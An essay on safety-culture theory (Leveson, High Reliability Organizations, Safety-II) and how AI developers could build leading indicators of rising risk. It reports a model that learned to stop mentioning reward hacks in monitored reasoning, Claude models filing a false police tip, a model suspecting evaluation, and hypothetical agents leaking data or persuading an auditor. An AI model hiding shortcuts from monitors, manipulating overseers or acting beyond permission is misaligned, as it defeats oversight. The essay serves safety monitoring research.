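An independent authority can decline too. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld say that the strong safety program NASA set up after the Apollo fire kept its name while most of its important functions disappeared or went to contractors. In *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture*, Leveson, Barrett and colleagues (2005) add that the protections NASA introduced after losing Challenger in 1986 slowly degraded, and that similar pressures later contributed to the loss of Columbia. They argue that changes to rules and job descriptions tend not to last if people's shared values stay the same. Cultural decline is hard for insiders to see because each step is small.

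A written safety philosophy makes the decline easier to detect. It records how managers assume people will make decisions, so anyone can check whether people still decide that way. Leveson distrusts the usual attitude surveys, but she accepts surveys for this purpose, which take their questions from the philosophy. An attitude survey might ask workers whether they agree that safety is important. If the philosophy promises to reward openness, a survey based on it might ask engineers and managers what happened the last time they reported a problem that threatened a deadline. A bad answer would show which promise the organization is breaking.

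People may still give the answer they think their managers want, so it would help to compare the survey with other evidence, such as records of who got promoted. Large organizations also need separate results for different groups. NASA's centers, projects and engineering disciplines have their own subcultures, and an average could hide a subculture in which people are afraid to speak.

Rewarding the groups with the fewest accidents and incidents can make those counts unreliable. Leveson describes attempts to promote safety this way. Reported incidents fell, but serious accidents increased because the groups hid minor events that investigators could have learned from. She would encourage reporting instead.

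### High Reliability Organizations

Researchers on High Reliability Organizations (HROs) take a rival approach to Leveson's. They study organizations that do dangerous work with few disasters, and try to identify what those organizations have in common. Their cases include two aircraft carriers, US air traffic control and firefighting teams.

Their argument is strongest on people who do act on warnings. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini reported that even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can abort a landing, and that whoever notices a problem is responsible for it until somebody solves it or takes it over. They also found that people in these organizations fear being "lulled into supposing they have prepared for every contingency". This fear is the opposite of the complacency that worries Leveson, and it seems to last through years of success.

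In their 2011 paper, Dulac and colleagues reply that HRO researchers chose unusually favorable cases. By La Porte and Consolini's own account, the people in these organizations know almost everything technical about their work, but NASA's engineers did not fully understand why foam came off the shuttle's tank. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence, while NASA had to justify its budget with launches. The sailor can also only stop a landing, not approve one. These are good reasons not to expect that copying a carrier's habits would have saved Columbia. They are weaker reasons against letting a junior engineer halt a launch, because that, like stopping a landing, is the safer choice.

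Dulac and colleagues also criticize Karlene Roberts's definition of a highly reliable organization. She proposed counting how many times an organization could have had a catastrophe but did not, and calling it highly reliable if the count is in the tens of thousands. But if a catastrophe is possible every second, a plant that has one every day would qualify, because it avoids more than 86,000 others each day. An accident rate for a particular activity would be a better measure.

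Their other main objection is that HRO researchers confuse reliability with safety. They would call an operator who breaks a bad rule to prevent an accident safe but unreliable. HRO researchers also want operators to break such rules, so this part of the dispute is largely about what "reliable" means. Dulac and colleagues concede that aircraft carriers have a very strong safety culture and that other organizations should copy much of it.

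Leveson is harsher in her 2026 paper, where she writes that organizations which follow HRO principles "religiously" have had some of the worst accidents of the past 30 years. She cites the investigations of Texas City and Deepwater Horizon. She doesn't say which principles the companies followed, and the missing sensors at Texas City are hard to reconcile with a constant fear of the unexpected. Her choice of two accidents also raises the selection problem.

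### Safety-II

Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, contrasts two approaches, which he calls Safety-I and Safety-II. In Safety-I, people try to make sure that as few things as possible go wrong, and they mostly react to accidents. In Safety-II, they try to make sure that as many things as possible go right. He argues that work usually succeeds because people constantly adjust it to the conditions, but that the same adjustments sometimes combine to cause a loss. An organization that tried to eliminate them would lose the successes too, so he recommends that investigators first build "an account of everyday, successful performance" and then look for how its variations could lead to a loss of control.

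Leveson's first objection, also made in *Safety III* (2020), is that Safety-I describes almost nothing that engineers do. They have tried to prevent accidents in advance for at least 70 years. In 2026 she extends this to healthcare, where she says the reactive approach has never prevailed. But four months earlier she and her colleagues had offered the VHA a way to turn patient safety from a reactive process into a proactive one. Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues defend Hollnagel on similar grounds in *Resilience Engineering concepts, Safety-II language, FRAM practice, and co-creating communities*, saying that patient safety developed around simple models of error and compliance and that he offered an alternative based on whole systems. Hollnagel's description of Safety-I seems unfair to aviation but fairly accurate for many hospitals.

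Leveson also finds "things that go right" too vague to guide anyone. A chemical plant, for example, can meet its production quota and pollute the river on the same day. The criticism is fair, and it matters for monitoring because an organization that counts successes has to say which ones are relevant to safety.

Her most important objection is that success can teach people the wrong lesson. Operators used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before a design flaw caused it to give a patient a massive overdose. People who skip a step without harm conclude that it was unnecessary. She adds that workers can adapt only if the design allows it. The operators at the Fukushima nuclear plant were highly trained, but they lost their instruments and the means to respond when the tsunami flooded the electrical equipment in the basement.

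In practice the two sides are closer than this suggests. Leveson and colleagues tell the VHA that when staff depart from written procedures, managers should find out why and rewrite the procedures accordingly, rather than force compliance. This requires studying ordinary work, much as Hollnagel recommends. The blog post *safe by design* (2020) takes a sensible middle position, arguing that relying on human adaptation is dangerous but inevitable, so organizations should both design for safety and build expertise.

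Leveson says she can't understand Hollnagel's claim that "things basically happen in the same way" whatever the outcome, but one of her own cases illustrates it. A nurse did not give a patient a certain drug before surgery. She had never given it in similar cases, and no harm had followed. This time the procedure was new to the hospital and required the drug, but nobody had told her. Someone watching her ordinary work could have learned that she did not give the drug. To see that this had become dangerous, they would also have needed a hazard analysis of the new procedure.

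## How could an AI developer use these ideas to detect rising risk?

The nurse's habit became dangerous because the hospital had introduced a new procedure. AI developers make a similar change every few months when they replace the model at the center of their systems, and a safeguard that worked with one model may not work with the next.

Leveson has mostly written about software in general rather than AI. Leveson and Thomas (2023), in *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems*, say that almost all accidents occur after some type of change. They want engineers to record the assumptions behind a design and to use leading indicators to notice critical changes. They also ask how anyone will ensure that an AI component meets its safety requirements, but do not answer the question. Leveson (2024), in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, lists extending STPA to machine learning and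 leading indicators as separate items of new research, and does not connect the two.

Leveson and Thomas also say that engineers cannot assure the safety of a complex system after building it. Although they were not writing specifically about AI models, their claim is uncomfortable for AI developers, who learn much of what a model can do by testing it after training.

### Hazard analyses of AI systems

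In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) used Leveson's lessons to argue that developers can't make an AI system safe through technical choices about the model alone. The hazard analysis also has to cover the people who use the system and the institutions around it.

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) analyzed a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy, and the hazard is that it sends confidential data outside the company. The control structure includes the models that monitor the agent, a human auditor, and the team that can shut the agent down. In one scenario, the team notices an attempted leak but delays the shutdown because of pressure to finish the research. In another, the agent persuades the auditor to approve suspicious work. In a third, a command to erase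 the agent's memory fails, and nobody can confirm whether it worked.

Mylius compared these results with an earlier published safety argument for the same setup and found causes that that argument had not made explicit. But Mylius acknowledges that the earlier argument was only a sketch, so the comparison does not show that STPA would find more than a developer's own safety team. Mylius suggests a fairer test, in which one or two people at a developer run STPA on a single threat and compare their list of hazards with the existing one.

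*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) lists ways people could lose control of a system that contains AI, for analysts to use as prompts. In some, operators misjudge the model, for example by underestimating its capabilities or taking good behavior in tests as proof of good behavior in use. In others, the safety rules are out of date, or people depend on the system too much to turn it off.

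Barrett and colleagues add that controls often weaken before a loss, and that audits and reviews of changes can give "weak signals" that this is happening. They do not say what an auditor should measure or what result should cause alarm. They also leave out the layers of management above the operators, where Leveson finds many causes of accidents.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, compare AI development with past disasters and argue that developers mistake good test scores for safety. (AUC is a common measure of how well a model performs.) They consider STAMP promising for AI, but ask whether it needs changes for systems that learn from examples instead of following written instructions. They also warn that people may assume a system is safe because it has passed a STAMP analysis, and that a more detailed analysis makes this more likely. For example, Mylius's analysis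 covers one of 18 hazards, and only after deployment, so a developer could fix every problem in it and still have 17 hazards to examine.

Mylius, Barrett and colleagues, and Kroll and colleagues do not go as far as building leading indicators. Dietterich (2025) comes closer to monitoring in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, which proposes detecting near misses and departures from the conditions for which engineers designed a system. Checking for such departures tests an assumption in Leveson's sense.

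A developer could also derive indicators from Mylius's scenarios with little extra work, because each cause in them is a failed assumption. For example, the developer assumes that the command to erase the agent's memory works. Engineers could check this by giving the agent a harmless password before each reset and asking for it afterwards.

### Three assumptions about the model

The indicators below are illustrations. They start from real incidents and assessments, but their schedules and thresholds are invented.

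Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehavior such as reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that scores well without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. The model could then reduce the penalty by not mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning.

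Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results of this small run, which was not part of any production model. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those signs are a good guide to the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone monitoring only the wording of the reasoning would have seen a large improvement.

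An indicator for this might be:

- Assumption: when the model takes a shortcut, its written reasoning mentions it.
- How to check it: engineers give the model tasks with known shortcuts and determine from the finished work alone whether it took them. They then calculate the share that the reasoning did not mention.
- When to check it: every week during training, and after any change to what the training rewards or penalizes.
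- Action: at 20%, the engineers look for a cause and correct it. At 30%, the developer stops treating clean reasoning as evidence that the model behaved well.

The engineers have to detect the shortcuts without using the reasoning, or they will miss the same ones as the monitor. They also need a large sample. If the true share is still 11.2%, a sample of 20 shortcuts will reach the 20% threshold by chance about 18% of the time, while a sample of 500 almost never will. The check after a change in rewards is there because of a second Google run. In that run, the part of the training that assigned the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty had caused the drop.

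Developers also assume that they will quickly notice when a model does something unintended. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its Claude models had taken such actions on real websites. One submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it.

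The obvious measure is the average time between an unintended action and its discovery. But actions that nobody discovers never enter the average, so a developer whose monitoring had stopped working altogether would have a perfect record. Drills avoid this problem:

- Assumption: staff learn within 24 hours of any unintended action on an outside website.
- How to check it: a separate team runs a script that imitates such actions on websites the developer owns, without telling the people who do the monitoring.
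- When to check it: 20 times a month, and whenever models get access to a new tool.
- Action: if staff miss two or more in a month, the developer cuts off live internet access in its evaluations until it has fixed the monitoring.

Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, but only after discovering what its models had done. A failed drill might have led it to do so earlier. Reporting needs a separate deadline, because staff can detect an action within hours and then spend weeks deciding whom to tell. These measures, like the catalyst check at Moerdijk, are easier to propose after the event.

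The last of the three assumptions is that a model isn't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. In an October 2026 review, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of such harm from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Growth in capability is therefore a signpost, because a more capable model would remove the main reason for thinking the risk is low.

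- Assumption: no model the developer uses could cause a catastrophe, even if it tried.
- How to check it: evaluators from outside the team that built the model test the specific abilities that the risk assessment says it lacks.
- When to check it: before anyone in the company starts using a new model, and during training if its scores rise faster than forecast.
- Action: at a lower threshold, the developer starts building safeguards that would keep the risk low even with a more capable model. At an upper threshold, it does not use the model until outside reviewers have accepted the evidence for those safeguards.

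The lower threshold has to leave enough time to build and test the safeguards. Suppose the risk assessment is valid up to a score of 70 on some test, and new models' scores rise by 5 points a month. If the safeguards take four months, work on them has to start by the time a model scores 50.

This assumption differs from the one at Moerdijk because nobody at Shell wanted the catalyst to change, while an AI developer is trying to make its models more capable. The developer should therefore expect the assumption to fail and plan for it. Developers already do this to some extent. Mylius reports that their published safety frameworks commit them to specific protective measures once a model reaches certain capabilities, which is much like a signpost with the action written in advance. The frameworks are weaker on finding hazards. They mention workshops and discussions with experts, but Mylius found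 no description of a systematic method.

### Who checks the developer?

These indicators help only if the people who receive the warning don't explain it away. Kroll and colleagues describe how Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that a rise in interest rates would threaten the bank's bonds. The department then changed core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and a run on its deposits followed. The plant at Bhopal had similarly raised the threshold of its temperature alarm.

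A developer could watch for this with an organizational indicator, again with invented numbers:

- Assumption: safety reviewers have enough time and authority to delay a release.
- How to check it: an outside auditor compares the time planned for each review with the time the reviewers actually had. The auditor also counts exceptions to the safety policy, and thresholds that managers relaxed after seeing a result.
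- When to check it: after every release, and immediately if managers bring a release date forward.
- Action: if the reviewers had less than three-quarters of the planned time, or if managers relaxed a threshold after seeing a result, the board hears from the reviewers before it allows another release.

Managers will sometimes have good reasons to change a threshold, such as a faulty test. They can still do so under this indicator, but they have to explain the change to someone who isn't responsible for the release date.

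An organization like METR could do the audit if the developer gave it access to internal records. Public documents would not be enough. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its risk report, METR came to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The auditor also needs some influence. Kroll and colleagues warn that a critic without independence, information, protection from retaliation or influence over decisions may only give the appearance of scrutiny. Among the AI industry's problems, they list safety reviews that cannot veto a release, though they do not say how many developers have them.

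### Where AI differs from aircraft and chemical plants

An AI model might behave better because an auditor is watching, which the refrigeration unit at Bhopal could not do. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering this possibility doesn't necessarily change a model's behavior, but if it does, the test results will be a poor guide to what the model does in ordinary use.

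This objection applies less to the second and fourth indicators, because the drills use a script to test the staff and their monitoring tools, and the audit of safety reviews relies on company records. The other two indicators depend on how the model behaves in tests. A developer could add to its list the assumption that the model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, and compare test results with samples of ordinary work. That comparison should reveal a model that takes more shortcuts when it thinks nobody is checking. It would be much less useful for revealing a dangerous ability that the model never uses in ordinary work. METR was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

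AI may also change too fast for the reviews to keep up. In the example above, if scores began rising by 10 points a month instead of 5, work on the safeguards would have to start at a score of 30, which the latest model has already passed. But a developer controls most of these changes. It decides when to start using a new model, so it can wait until the checks are finished.

Faster analysis would shorten the wait. Mylius expects developers to reuse much of an STPA from one model or product to the next. That seems plausible for the analysis of the staff and tools around a model, but less so for the analysis of the model itself. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) proposes that language models do part of the analysis, with people overseeing the critical steps. That oversight matters because Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety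 assessment*, found weaknesses in the analyses that ChatGPT and Gemini produced on their own. Newer models probably do better, but a developer that asks a model to analyze its own risks is assuming that the model will be honest about them.

A more basic difference is that nobody designs the inside of an AI model the way engineers designed TCAS. Those engineers could write down the assumption about 600 knots because they had used it to choose the system's requirements. A trained model has no record of such assumptions. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, write that the usual way of assuring a critical component requires a nearly complete understanding of its behavior, which people consider infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore trust the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that engineers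 do understand. For example, engineers can list the assumptions behind a program that stops a model from sending data to unapproved addresses, because they designed the program.

Barrett and colleagues point out that people's inner workings, like AI's, are hard to observe, and that STPA has long covered systems that include people. They concede that AI may differ from people in speed and in the scale at which it could deceive.

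A developer can also monitor an assumption about a model, such as one about its written reasoning, without knowing why the assumption holds. But the developer then has no way to know in advance what might make it fail, and so will have trouble choosing signposts. Experiments can reveal some of these causes, as Google's did when it linked the hidden shortcuts to a penalty on the reasoning.

Finally, a developer may see a warning and ignore it because its competitors are not slowing down. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports that David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, thinks the industry is not taking safety nearly seriously enough as it races to build more powerful systems. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) reports that Robinson wants "careful, time-consuming planning" before releases. Competitive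 pressure also causes the delayed shutdown in Mylius's scenario, and the problem is worse because security staff lack the authority to insist.

Kroll and colleagues describe a partial answer from the technology industry. Many large online services have an "error budget", a limit on how unreliable the service may be before the company delays new features. For example, a service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. Managers can often override the limit, but they then have to hold a formal review of what went wrong, which discourages overrides. Kroll and colleagues say the arrangement works because leaders commit to it before they know which launch it will delay.

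An AI developer could treat its own thresholds the same way. This would probably work best for problems that embarrass the company or drive away customers, such as false tips to the police. Outages also cost the company money, which gives it a reason to respect an error budget. But most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people, while the developer alone would pay for a delay. Kroll and colleagues think that when safety conflicts with a company's interests even in the long run, the commitment has to come from outside, for instance through regulation. A regulator could require developers to publish their thresholds and the action each one triggers, and penalize developers that don't take those actions.
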